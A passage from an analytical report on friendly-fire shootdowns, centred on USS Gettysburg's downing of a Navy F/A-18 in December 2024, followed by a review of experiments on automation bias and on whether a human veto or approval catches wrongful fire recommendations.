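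The Navy looks for such errors by linking real combat systems at several sites on land. Engineers feed every site the same scripted radar inputs at the same moment, over simulated versions of Link 16 and CEC, and record how the systems react. Operators do very little in these runs because the aim is to test how the systems behave together. The tests can therefore show whether two ships' computers will produce conflicting data on a track, but not how a crew will respond to the conflict.

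### How one jet becomes two tracks

A hypothetical example shows how a correlation error can spread. A radar aircraft, a cruiser and a destroyer share a data link, and a friendly fighter is flying home.

1. The radar aircraft tracks the fighter as number 5012 and labels it friendly because it has received the fighter's PPLI message.
2. The cruiser's radar has a one-degree bearing error and places the fighter 1.75 km from track 5012. Its software merges tracks only if they are within 1 km, so it opens a new track, 6120. It has no IFF reply for this track, labels it unknown and sends it to the other units.
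3. The destroyer's radar detects one object. Its software matches the object to 6120, which happens to be closer, and adopts the label "unknown".
4. The radar aircraft develops a fault and the fighter's PPLI messages stop getting through. Nobody is updating 5012 any longer, so it disappears from the screens.
5. The cruiser's crew asks the destroyer whether it also has an unknown aircraft at that position. The destroyer's crew answers that it does.

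In step 5, the destroyer confirms that an object is there but takes the label from the cruiser, so its answer sounds like a second opinion but isn't an independent identification. Before step 4, an operator might have noticed two tracks flying side by side and suspected a duplicate, but after that step only the wrong track remains.

CEC makes step 2 less likely, because every unit works from the same measurements and the software corrects for misaligned radars. But the IFF reply still has to be attached to the pooled track. If that fails, every unit may have an accurate track of a friendly jet with nothing to mark it as friendly. One of the faults aboard Gettysburg was of this kind, but the rest of the example doesn't reconstruct what happened there.

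### The night of December 21

Gettysburg was an Aegis cruiser in the group led by the carrier Harry S. Truman. The carrier entered the Red Sea on December 14, 2024, and the cruiser followed on December 18. By then the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, had tried to attack US Navy forces in the Red Sea more than 200 times, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

The Navy published its 152-page investigation in December 2025 with many passages blacked out. The most detailed public timeline is in *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, which Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer, wrote using the redacted report. Shukla gives the wrong date for the report's release and the wrong name for the operation, so details that appear only in that account warrant some caution. The times below are Greenwich times from Shukla, except for the return of Link 16 and the last row, which come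 from Air Force Times.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1649 | Fighters take off to protect the ships, with working data links |
| 1711 | An E-2D radar aircraft takes off and starts a CEC network |
| 1815 | Gettysburg reports that it has lost Link 16 |
| 1821 | The E-2D reports three possible cruise missiles 175 nautical miles away and sends fighters after them |
| 2003 | Strike aircraft report that they have released their weapons and start back; the E-2D tracks eight more threats |
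| 2109 | Two warships each fire at an incoming missile; Link 16 returns at about this time |
| 2151 | The last strike aircraft have landed, but tankers, some fighters and the E-2D are still in the air |
| 2323 | Gettysburg detects two inbound tracks |
| 2324–2325 | Gettysburg fires an SM-2 missile at the first track |
| About 40 seconds later | Gettysburg fires a second SM-2 at the other track |
| Until almost 2330 | The battle watch captain gives no order to stop firing |

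The crew mistook the tracks of two F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to land on the carrier for anti-ship cruise missiles. The first jet had been working as a tanker and had recently refueled the second. This first jet was flying at 300 knots, was passing 2,000 feet and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. They were guiding it in when another ship in the group was about to attack it.

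The two aviators watched the missile rise and assumed it was meant for a drone they had been looking for, until it turned toward them. They ejected just before it hit, and rescuers recovered both.

The crew of the second jet, about five nautical miles behind, saw the explosion and then another launch. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the pilot lit the afterburners, kept a hand on the ejection handle and told the weapons officer to wait one more second. They saw its motor burn out, and the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind them. Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

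A helicopter was in danger too. Shukla writes that it was about to land on Gettysburg when the first launch, which nobody had warned the crew about, dazzled their night-vision goggles. The ship waved the helicopter off to one side and fired the second missile while the aircraft was still close by.

### Five weakened sources of identification

Several systems could have identified the jets, and all of them had problems that night or shortly before.

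| System | What it could have contributed | Its condition |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | An encrypted Mode 5 reply from each jet | Repeated failures; replies sometimes stale, missing or not matched to CEC tracks |
| Link 16 | Each jet's own report of its position and identity | Degraded for weeks; down for about three hours that evening |
| CEC | One accurate track from several radars | Known faults when the ship deployed |
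| Gettysburg's main radar | A continuous track back to each jet's earlier position | Coverage reduced for the helicopter landing until shortly before the shots |
| The E-2D's radar | A view from above | Malfunctioning |

According to Shukla, the watch officer's logbook shows an average of 11 Mode 5 IFF "casualties" a day in the week before the shootdown. The Navy defines a casualty as a fault that the crew cannot fix within 48 hours, so the logbook must follow a looser definition, probably any interruption. In the last five hours before the shootdown, IFF failed and needed resetting five times, or about once an hour, which is more than twice the week's average rate.

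Nobody reported those five failures up the chain of command, although the strike group's standing orders required working IFF on every ship. The watch in the cruiser's combat information center changed while the jets were returning. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the incoming operators did not know IFF was malfunctioning.

This affected how much weight they should have given a missing reply. Suppose a working IFF system gets no reply from 2 percent of friendly aircraft, and an enemy missile never replies. A missing reply then multiplies the odds that a track is hostile by 50. If a faulty system gets no reply from half of all friendly aircraft, a missing reply only doubles those odds. With these invented figures, operators who wrongly believed IFF was working would overestimate the odds that a track was hostile by a factor of 25.

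Air Force Times reports that the crew also mistakenly thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. This made their first mistake more dangerous, because they assumed anything flying toward the ships was an enemy, and an "unknown" label did not make them doubt it.

The five weaknesses in the table were not all independent. TWZ lists "IFF not correlating with CEC" among the faults sailors described, so one bad connection spoiled information from two systems. A Navy official told reporters that the problem between IFF and the rest of the combat system existed across the fleet, not just on cruisers. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) nevertheless states that no mechanical failure contributed to the shootdown. This is hard to reconcile with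 the list of faults unless "mechanical" excludes software and electronics.

The reduced radar coverage may have misled the crew in a way nobody planned for. When a radar has tracked a jet for half an hour, the crew can check its history, including where it came from. If full coverage returned only shortly before the shots, the two jets could have appeared suddenly, at low altitude and close to the ships, as a sea-skimming missile does. The public findings do not confirm this, but it would be a good example of Perrow's complex interactions, because a routine helicopter landing would have made friendly aircraft look like a threat.

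### The captain's decision

According to Shukla, three people on Gettysburg took part in the decision: the captain, the anti-air warfare coordinator, and the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons on the captain's behalf. The crew announced on the radio that the ship was engaging the first track, and they justified the shot as self-defense.

Every account treats the shot as the captain's decision. Aegis can fire without a human decision in Auto-Special, so the ship was presumably in a mode that requires a person to approve the shot. The Gettysburg shootdown was therefore a mistaken shot that people approved, as in the Vincennes case and probably the Tornado case.

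Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They found that the captain had a poor grasp of the situation, that the team in the combat information center could not help him regain a clear one, and that the crew had relied too much on the accuracy of information from the ship's equipment.

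According to Shukla's timeline, only one or two minutes passed between detection and the first launch. Even so, the first jet's speed and altitude were reasons to look again. It was flying at 300 knots (154 meters per second), about half the speed of an Exocet, and at 2,000 feet (about 610 meters), far above the height of a sea-skimming missile, though neither figure rules out every kind of cruise missile. The Washington Times reports that the crew should have known from "multiple data points" that the aircraft were friendly.

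Checking speed and altitude would have taken only seconds on either ship. Vincennes's crew were fighting gunboats at the time, while Gettysburg's had faced hours of missile and drone attacks. Business Insider, which reviewed the investigation before its release, reports that there was some confusion about whether the attack was over and that fatigue may have played a role.

### A veto from another ship

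The strike group used "command by negation", in which a subordinate commander acts on his own judgment unless a superior says no. Gettysburg's captain was responsible for the group's air and missile defense, so he didn't need to ask the carrier for permission to fire.

This arrangement gave the engagement two layers of human control. The cruiser could fire only if its captain approved, and the admiral and staff on the carrier could stop the shot but did not have to approve it. The carrier staff's role was like that of an operator supervising an automatic mode, except that they and the admiral were supervising another crew.

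The veto failed. At 2325, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols where the cruiser had reported a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread but that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire, cease fire or break off for almost five minutes. TWZ adds that some calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored.

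Investigators concluded that the admiral should have stopped the shot at the second jet, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). If the two launches were only 40 seconds apart, that would have been very hard, because someone on the carrier would have had to hear the first report, connect it with the jets in the landing pattern, tell the admiral and get an order through to the cruiser. The staff had a better chance of preventing both shots by telling Gettysburg beforehand which aircraft were still in the air. Investigators also found that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident.

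The second launch also tests Scharre's argument that requiring approval for each shot keeps a mistake from being repeated. Approval did not prevent the second mistake, because the captain ordered that shot before he had any sign that the first was wrong. The crew did not fire at the third jet, but the public findings do not explain why.

It is also unclear what saved the second jet. Its crew flew an evasive maneuver, and both they and Shukla say the missile's motor burned out before it passed the jet. The Washington Times reports that the missile "deactivated" before impact. If someone aboard Gettysburg sent an abort command, an operator did correct the error, though very late. No published account describes such a command, so luck and the pilot's flying are the more likely explanation.

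### Training and organization

The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three contributing causes, all involving people rather than equipment: too little training between the cruiser and the rest of the group, too little "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion across the group. Forceful backup means that sailors speak up, insistently if necessary, when they think a superior is making a mistake.

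Gettysburg and the carrier appear to have hardly worked together before the shootdown. The cruiser operated with the group on only seven of the preceding 45 days. The Aviationist reports that a shortage of refueling ships had earlier cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. One strike group official told investigators that the crews never got the chance to find out what did not work and try something else.

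The cruiser's crew also missed the planning for that night's strike. According to Shukla, they had a couple of printed slides from the briefing. The slides did not cover the fighters' defensive plan, the zones where ships and fighters could both engage targets, or the ranges at which one would hand a target to the other. When the Houthis responded sooner than expected, the strike group changed the plan in flight and assigned some of the strike aircraft to air defense. The change surprised the captain, who called his superiors to object.

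Shukla blames the shootdown on how the group divided responsibilities. An officer on the carrier controlled the defending fighters, while Gettysburg controlled missile defense, so safe shooting depended on constant coordination between two ships. Shukla argues that because IFF and data links were known to be unreliable, commanders should have replaced command by negation with tighter central control.

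Central control would have helped if the carrier's staff had a more accurate air picture than the cruiser, which they probably did because they were in contact with the returning jets. But central control needs reliable communications, and poor communications contributed to the shootdown. It also delays firing. After the second Patriot fratricide in 2003, a rule that batteries must ask before every shot left them nearly useless against ballistic missiles. A narrower rule might have been enough in this case, such as requiring the cruiser to check with the carrier's approach controllers before firing at anything near the landing pattern.

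The Navy's account fits high-reliability theory best, because it stresses shared training and the willingness to speak up. The equipment faults fit Leveson's theory at least as well, because neither the crew nor the admiral's staff had feedback about the state of the ship's IFF. Each weakness was known to somebody, but nobody had assessed them together. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in the region, wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" building up in the group.

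The Navy blacked out the names of those it held responsible and any punishments. The captain left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times reports that the Navy relieved him, while The Washington Times describes the end of a standard two-year tour, so his departure is weak evidence of how the Navy divided the blame between him and the equipment. The Navy's remedies included both software repairs and 15 new training initiatives.

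### Hessen and Kuwait

In February 2024, the German frigate Hessen fired at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Red Sea. Business Insider reports that the missiles never reached the drone because the frigate's radar system malfunctioned. Like Gettysburg, Hessen was defending against Houthi attacks when it fired on a friendly aircraft, but the faulty equipment that helped cause the mistaken shot in Gettysburg's case prevented the damage in Hessen's. Counting only the aircraft that friendly missiles destroy therefore understates how often crews misidentify friendly aircraft.

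CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss of three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait in March 2026 to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six aviators survived. The incident resembles the Gettysburg shootdown on a larger scale, but the statement did not name the weapon.

A few days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported a consensus that a Kuwaiti Patriot was responsible, but offered no direct evidence. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) is more specific and points to an aircraft. It relays a Wall Street Journal story in which an unnamed US official said the pilot of one Kuwaiti F/A-18 had launched three missiles at the American jets. In December,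 *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) still attributed the losses only to Kuwaiti air defenses, which could mean fighters as well as ground batteries. Because the weapon is unconfirmed and the best lead points to a pilot, the case cannot serve as evidence about surface-based systems.

### More warning, and more ways to share an error

The same network that failed to protect the Super Hornets had given the ships early warning a few hours before. The E-2D reported possible cruise missiles at 175 nautical miles (324 km), a distance that a missile flying at 250 meters per second needs more than 21 minutes to cover. A ship relying on its own radar might detect a sea-skimming missile at that speed less than two minutes before impact. With 21 minutes, commanders can send fighters to look at the target, a kind of check that was not available to Vincennes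 or to the crew that shot down the Tornado.

Networks also add a good way to recognize friendly aircraft, the PPLI message. It does not depend on the ship's interrogator, so a jet with a broken IFF transponder can still identify itself. The Tornado might have survived if it had been sending PPLI messages to a battery that could receive them.

But a shared picture also makes it harder to get an independent opinion. Suppose two ships each mislabel one friendly track in 100. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same aircraft only once in 10,000 cases. If a tenth of each ship's errors come from a shared cause, such as the same software fault, both will be wrong about 11 times in 10,000. Perrow listed common causes as a sign of complexity, and even a small one removes much of the protection that a second ship seems to provide. The fault between IFF and Aegis was a common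 cause of this kind, because ships across the fleet had it.

Networks may also fail less visibly than a single radar does. The screen shows when a ship's only radar stops, but if Link 16 drops for a few minutes or a reply fails to attach to a track, the screen still shows a full picture with one label missing. The Gettysburg watch saw two unknown aircraft, and their display did not necessarily show that the ship had temporarily lost much of its ability to recognize friendly aircraft.

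On the eight questions drawn from Perrow's signs, the Gettysburg case scores about 11 out of 12 for complexity and 7 out of 12 for coupling. The main radar and command computer had many jobs (3), the crew saw mostly symbols (3), and intermittent faults made the system very hard to predict (3). Links between units could have formed feedback loops, but there is no evidence that the false identification came back to the ship as confirmation (2). On coupling, the crew had limited time (2) and some choice in the order of steps (2). Other ships and fighters could have dealt with a real missile (1), and the group had some slack, though a new watch and weakened sensors had reduced it (2).

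That coupling score is lower than the 9 for Vincennes, which had fewer substitutes and a crew fighting two battles at once. The network provided slack, including other ships, fighters in the air and controllers talking to the jets. Gettysburg's crew did not use it, partly because they did not know they needed it. A display that warned "IFF unreliable" beside every unknown track would have given them a reason to call the carrier. But with 11 interruptions a day, the warning would be on so often that operators might learn to ignore it, as the sailor aboard Stark did when he silenced the missile alarm.

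## Experiments on whether a human veto catches errors

Accident records cannot show how often operators catch a machine's mistakes, because a wrong shot that nobody fires seldom leads to an inquiry. Experimenters can count both outcomes, since they know which recommendations were wrong. What matters most is the catch rate, the share of wrongful recommendations that the operator stops:

wrongful shots = wrongful recommendations × (1 − catch rate)

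As an illustration, suppose a system wrongly recommends four shots during a campaign. An operator who catches 90 percent of such errors lets through 0.4 wrongful shots on average, and one who catches 10 percent lets through 3.6. Both operators have the same authority to veto a shot, but Scharre's argument that a person can act as a circuit breaker holds only for the first.

An experiment also needs to measure the false refusal rate, the share of correct recommendations that the operator blocks, because an operator who refuses every recommendation would catch every error but be useless in practice.

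### A veto in a simulated air defense battery

*Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems* (Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick, 1985), a study for the US Army, is one of the oldest and most direct tests. Its 24 participants came from schools and universities in northern Virginia and needed no air defense experience. Aircraft symbols moved down a screen, and participants had about a minute to decide whether each one was friendly or hostile before it came into range. They earned six cents for each correct answer.

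The computer used four cues, such as whether the aircraft was in a safe-passage corridor. Each cue pointed to the right answer 60 percent of the time. A fifth cue, the side of the screen where the aircraft appeared, was right 76 percent of the time. Only the participants could use it, and they had to learn its value from experience.

The experiment compared three ways of sharing the work:

- In the manual condition, the participant identified every aircraft.
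- In the override condition, the computer labeled every aircraft, and its label stood unless the participant reversed it. This is a veto.
- In the screening condition, the computer labeled an aircraft only if at least three of its four cues agreed. Otherwise it asked the participant.

At low load, six aircraft were on the screen and a new one appeared every 11 seconds. At high load there were 15, with a new one every four seconds.

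Chinnis and colleagues focused on aircraft for which the computer's cues split two against two, so its label was no better than chance. The best response for these aircraft was to follow the fifth cue. The table gives the share of best responses.

| | Low load | High load |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 74.6% | 61.3% |
| Override | 71.7% | 64.5% |
| Screening | 72.2% | 70.9% |
| Computer alone (calculated) | 50% | 50% |

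The override scores give an approximate catch rate. About half of the computer's labels in these cases contradicted the fifth cue, so a participant who never intervened would score about 50 percent, and one who reversed all the bad labels and no good ones would score 100. A score of 71.7 percent means that participants reversed bad labels at a rate 43 percentage points higher than good ones. At high load the difference fell to 29 points. If participants never reversed a good label, their catch rates were 43 percent and, at high load, 29 percent. If they reversed some good labels, their catch rates were higher.

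Even the best response was often wrong, because the fifth cue was misleading 24 percent of the time. Under override, participants identified about 61 percent of these aircraft correctly at low load and 58 percent at high load, compared with 50 percent for the computer alone. Information that the computer lacked therefore improved accuracy, but a heavier workload reduced the gain.

Screening held up best under load, presumably because it directed people to the doubtful aircraft. At high load, its advantage over manual control was clear, but its advantage over the veto fell just short of statistical significance. Screening depends on the computer correctly identifying which cases are uncertain. The Tornado in 2003 met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so a screening system with those criteria might have presented it as a settled case.

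### Approval compared with a veto

Requiring approval may not be safer than allowing a veto, because people can approve an action without understanding it. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents. Each descent contained a conflict, either because the air traffic controller's instructions had incompatible goals or because the aircraft's automation carried them out inappropriately.

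The automation needed the pilots' consent, but they often missed the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure. They were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blamed poor feedback and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what the system would do next. The officer in the F/A-18 shootdown apparently made a similar mistake by ordering launchers to "ready" without expecting a launch. The pilots were trained professionals, but flying a descent is a different task from identifying a target.

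Experiments that directly compare approval with veto are small. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tested 12 students, officer trainees and active-duty military personnel. Each supervised four simulated armed drones. In the most automated of four versions of the software, the software armed and fired the weapons, and the operator had up to 30 seconds to veto each action. In the other three, the operator fired the weapons, with varying amounts of help in planning.

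Sometimes a text message removed a target from the list, and an operator who missed or forgot the message could destroy that target by mistake. Participants made this error seven times in nominally 36 opportunities in the busy sessions (roughly 19 percent) and once in nominally 24 in the quieter sessions (roughly 4 percent).

The veto group made more of these errors than two of the other groups, and Cummings and Mitchell saw signs of automation bias. The difference was not statistically significant, but with three people in each group, only a very large effect would have reached significance. The veto group also scored highest on questions about what was currently happening, though this result was marginal too. If the higher score reflects a real effect, operators can follow a situation well and still fail to connect it with the shot the machine is about to take.

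Cummings and Mitchell also describe two earlier drone studies by Ruff and colleagues. Approval produced better performance than either manual control or a veto in the first study, but this advantage disappeared in the second. These studies do not support a general rule that approval catches more errors.

In *Automation Management Strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred automation that waits for their consent. Under high time pressure or workload, their preference shifted toward automation that acts unless they veto it, even though that is when they have the least time to use a veto.

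An operator with a veto must also decide when to step in. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods studied this problem with working air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers. An operator who intervenes early has little evidence that anything is wrong, but one who waits for better evidence may run out of time. In air defense, an interceptor's flight may last only a few seconds, which can leave no time to wait.

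### The Navy's program after Vincennes

The Navy's Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) program studied experienced naval officers working on air defense problems. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, trace the program to the Stark and Vincennes cases. A display that only made crews quicker or slower to fire would have helped with one of those errors and worsened the other.

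According to Hutchins and colleagues, about a dozen variables can help identify an aircraft, but most have overlapping values for threats and harmless traffic. Officers do not usually regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as a threat, and they worry more about one below 10,000. Flight 655 was at about 13,000 feet when Vincennes fired, in the range where altitude is least informative.

In the program's first experiments, experienced officers made several of the errors that investigators had argued about after the shootdown. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System* that officers mixed up track numbers, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and attributed one track's actions to another. Some kept their first assessment of a threat regardless of new information. Because officers made these mistakes in a simulator,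 without being under fire, the results make both of the leading explanations for the false descent more believable, but they can't establish which error happened aboard Vincennes.

Most errors in these early experiments, however, were failures to act. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison write in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* that overloaded officers neglected defensive measures and other steps that the rules of engagement required.

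The researchers then built a display that mostly showed reasons and left the conclusion to the officers. One panel plotted a track's altitude and range over time, so officers didn't have to remember whether it had been climbing. Another listed the evidence for and against calling the track a threat, along with the assumptions an officer would have to accept. The second panel was a response to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. Hutchins and colleagues cite an earlier study that found this bias in Navy personnel trained in air defense.

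Eight expert teams tested the display, each led by officers acting as captain and tactical action officer. Each team ran two scenarios with the new display and two without it. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions near a coast, with many ambiguous tracks and little time. With the display, teams identified more of the important tracks in the early and middle parts of a scenario, but the difference had disappeared by the end. They were also more likely to defend themselves in time against imminent threats, and they needed fewer messages to do so. They did not issue more warnings to aircraft or point fire-control radars at more of them.

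The crews were trained and did something close to their real job, which makes the experiment more relevant than most. But Morrison and colleagues did not measure how often a crew rejected a wrong recommendation to fire. Better defense against real threats does not show that crews attacked fewer harmless aircraft. The officers rated the panel of evidence highly for avoiding such attacks, but the published results do not include a count of mistaken shots.

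Experiments with Patriot officers suggest one reason why good evidence may not be enough. Adelman's *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing* describes work at the Army's Patriot simulation facility at Fort Bliss, Texas. Officers who received the same information in a different order could reach a different conclusion about an aircraft, whether they worked alone or in pairs. They relied mainly on the earlier information if they could explain away the latest item, and on the latest item if they could not. An officer who already thinks a track is hostile can explain away a missing radio reply or a civil transponder code more easily than a pilot saying that someone is shooting at him.

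### Wrong advice and little time

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides errors of automation bias into two kinds. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. In an error of commission, the person follows the machine's wrong advice. A mistaken shot that an operator approves is usually an error of commission, and most of the recent experiments test only for those.

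*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the most relevant recent experiment, which compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 civilians of similar age who had attended university. Participants had ten or seven seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side. They then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

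On the easier aircraft, where participants could check all three identifying features, the model-estimated rate of switching to the AI's wrong answer was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians. Cadets also responded more than civilians to how well tested the adviser was said to be. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one still in testing.

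Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the difference, but their design cannot establish this. The civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. They also did much worse in practice rounds, where they were right 52 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 77 percent for the cadets. The model adjusts for practice scores, but this may not remove the whole effect of skill.

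The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this is probably not the rate at which they wrongly refused it. The figure is supposed to cover only trials in which the AI contradicted the cadet. Each cadet saw five of the easier aircraft, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 trials should have included advice, whether or not it contradicted the cadet. The paper counts 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who kept a correct answer that the AI had endorsed would then count as rejecting the advice.

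If so, the 8.3 and 18.2 percent figures also look too favorable, because they include people who had no correct answer to give up. If both groups had been as accurate as they were in practice, cadets would have abandoned a correct answer about 11 percent of the time when the AI contradicted it, and civilians about 35 percent of the time.

People gave in to a robot's opinion far more often when they could not check the picture again. In the first experiment of *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, with symbols marking them as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to identify it from memory as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their choice at random, and they chose again before deciding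 whether to fire a simulated missile.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answers 58.3 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent. These figures imply that they abandoned about 53 percent of their correct answers and about 72 percent of their wrong ones, so they had some sense of when they were wrong. Those who kept their answers had been more confident from the start. Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to resemble real military targeting.

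The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, whereas the robot's partners had only a fading memory. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so the difference in their results is only suggestive. It does fit what Chinnis and colleagues found about information that the machine does not have. A Patriot operator looking at a symbol and a label may be more like the robot's partners than the cadets. The cadets also had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, but an air defense operator usually sees the computer's label first.

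Time pressure has similar effects in other fields. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, found an automation bias rate of about 7 percent. Participants relied more on the AI when a countdown was running.

People's own accounts are a poor guide to how much a machine's advice influences them. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of advice on ethical decisions in military scenarios, no one with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. Their reasons for agreeing may have been sincere, but people can also find reasons after the advice has changed their minds.

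### Long watches and rare errors

In combat, a wrong recommendation may come after days in which nothing happened. Norman Mackworth's experiments for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s showed that people watching for rare signals tend to miss more of them after about half an hour, which psychologists call a loss of vigilance. Army personnel told Chinnis and colleagues that Patriot operators were getting bored in the fully automatic mode in the early 1980s.

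Their own experiment could not reproduce that boredom, because a new aircraft appeared every few seconds. Performance did not differ significantly between the early and late parts of the two-hour sessions. The drone sessions lasted 30 minutes, and the cadets typically finished in 12 minutes. None of these experiments tested whether an operator would catch one bad track at the end of a quiet night.

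Errors were also unrealistically common. The advice to cadets was wrong about half the time, and Holbrook's robot contradicted people on half of the trials. Real systems give operators more reason to trust them. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A very reliable air defense computer would make fewer wrongful recommendations, but operators might catch a smaller share of them. If a better computer cut wrongful recommendations from four to two while the catch rate fell from 90 to 60 percent, the expected number of wrongful shots would double from 0.4 to 0.8.

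Other evidence suggests that laboratory experiments overstate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker bias, or none, when experts did tasks from their own work. Several of the studies that found clear bias used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answer. Combat crews are trained and have a very large stake. They also fear for their lives, which no laboratory reproduces.

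These differences affect the catch rate in opposite directions and by unknown amounts, so a rate measured on students or cadets is not an estimate for a Patriot crew. Comparisons within an experiment are more useful. Higher workload reduced performance in both the air defense and the drone tasks, and time pressure reduced the performance of trained pilots too. A designer can reasonably expect workload and time pressure to reduce performance in combat as well, but can't tell by how much.

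### What happens when the operator does not get to it

The default matters most for recommendations that the operator has no time to examine. A veto stops none of them, while under an approval rule a hurried operator may still approve some without checking. If *t* is the share of recommendations checked in time, *d* the share of checked errors that the operator detects, and *a* the share of unchecked recommendations approved anyway, then

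catch rate with a veto = *t* × *d*

catch rate with approval = *t* × *d* + (1 − *t*) × (1 − *a*)

The next table applies this to four wrongful recommendations and 20 correct ones. It assumes operators approve half of the recommendations they have no time to check, and wrongly refuse 5 percent of the real threats they do check. All the numbers are invented. "Good" information means operators detect 90 percent of the errors they check, as they might with a second radar or a radio call to the pilot. "Poor" information means they detect 10 percent, as when they see only the computer's label.

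| Share checked in time | Independent information | Wrongful shots: veto | Wrongful shots: approval | Real threats not fired on: veto | Real threats not fired on: approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Good | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 30% | Good | 2.9 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 7.3 |
| 90% | Poor | 3.6 | 3.4 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 30% | Poor | 3.9 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 7.3 |

When operators have plenty of time and good information, wrongful shots are about as common under a veto as under approval. Both rules fail when the information is poor, because even a careful operator is relying on the same information that led to the computer's mistake. Approval prevents many more wrongful shots only when time is short, because the system holds fire if the operator has not approved the shot. This also leaves about seven more real threats untouched. If hurried operators approved everything they had no time to check, the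 two rules would give identical results.

Bertuccelli estimated that failing to launch a Patriot could lead to thousands of deaths, while a mistaken launch at a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten people. By those estimates, crews should accept many mistaken launches to stop one missile, though the figure of fewer than ten would not apply to an airliner.

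## Comparisons of crews, training and software programs

Participants in an experiment have no unit, commander or years of drill. Armed forces decide who sits at an air defense console, how long that person trains and which mode the crew normally uses. If these decisions strongly affect risk, forces with similar automation should have different accident records, whereas a purely structural theory, in which complexity and tight coupling alone determine the risk, would predict similar records.

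### The Patriot Vigilance project

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, asked Army researchers how Patriot crews could become vigilant at the right moment. He described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army Research Laboratory responded with the Patriot Vigilance project, led by Hawley. That summer and fall, the team read documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewed people around Fort Bliss and watched crews train and operate. Vane wanted to know how the air defense branch had reached a point where accidents like the two shootdowns were almost inevitable, rather than to have the shootdowns reconstructed again.

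The team's explanation starts with "undisciplined automation", which Hawley defines as automating tasks without regard for the effect on human performance. Patriot's designers left the operators whatever tasks the computer could not handle, and paid little attention to what those tasks were, whether people could perform them, or how the Army should train operators for them.

Training was another contributing factor. The Army taught crews to fight air battles much as it taught them to set up their equipment, by repeating routines. Its evaluations scored those routines, so crews who mastered them believed they were ready for combat. The Army's board of inquiry criticized these "rote drills" and thought Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

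The Army also put inexperienced people in key posts at the batteries and the battalion command post. Operators who have seen only routine cases have little basis for doubting the computer in an unusual one. Bode and Watts cite Scharre's account that a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training decided to fire on the Tornado.

Hawley's team had access to classified documents and to people who knew the system well, but it studied only failures and did not compare the crews that fired with similarly trained crews that held fire. Hawley had also warned of such accidents in 1992, so he began with an explanation in mind.

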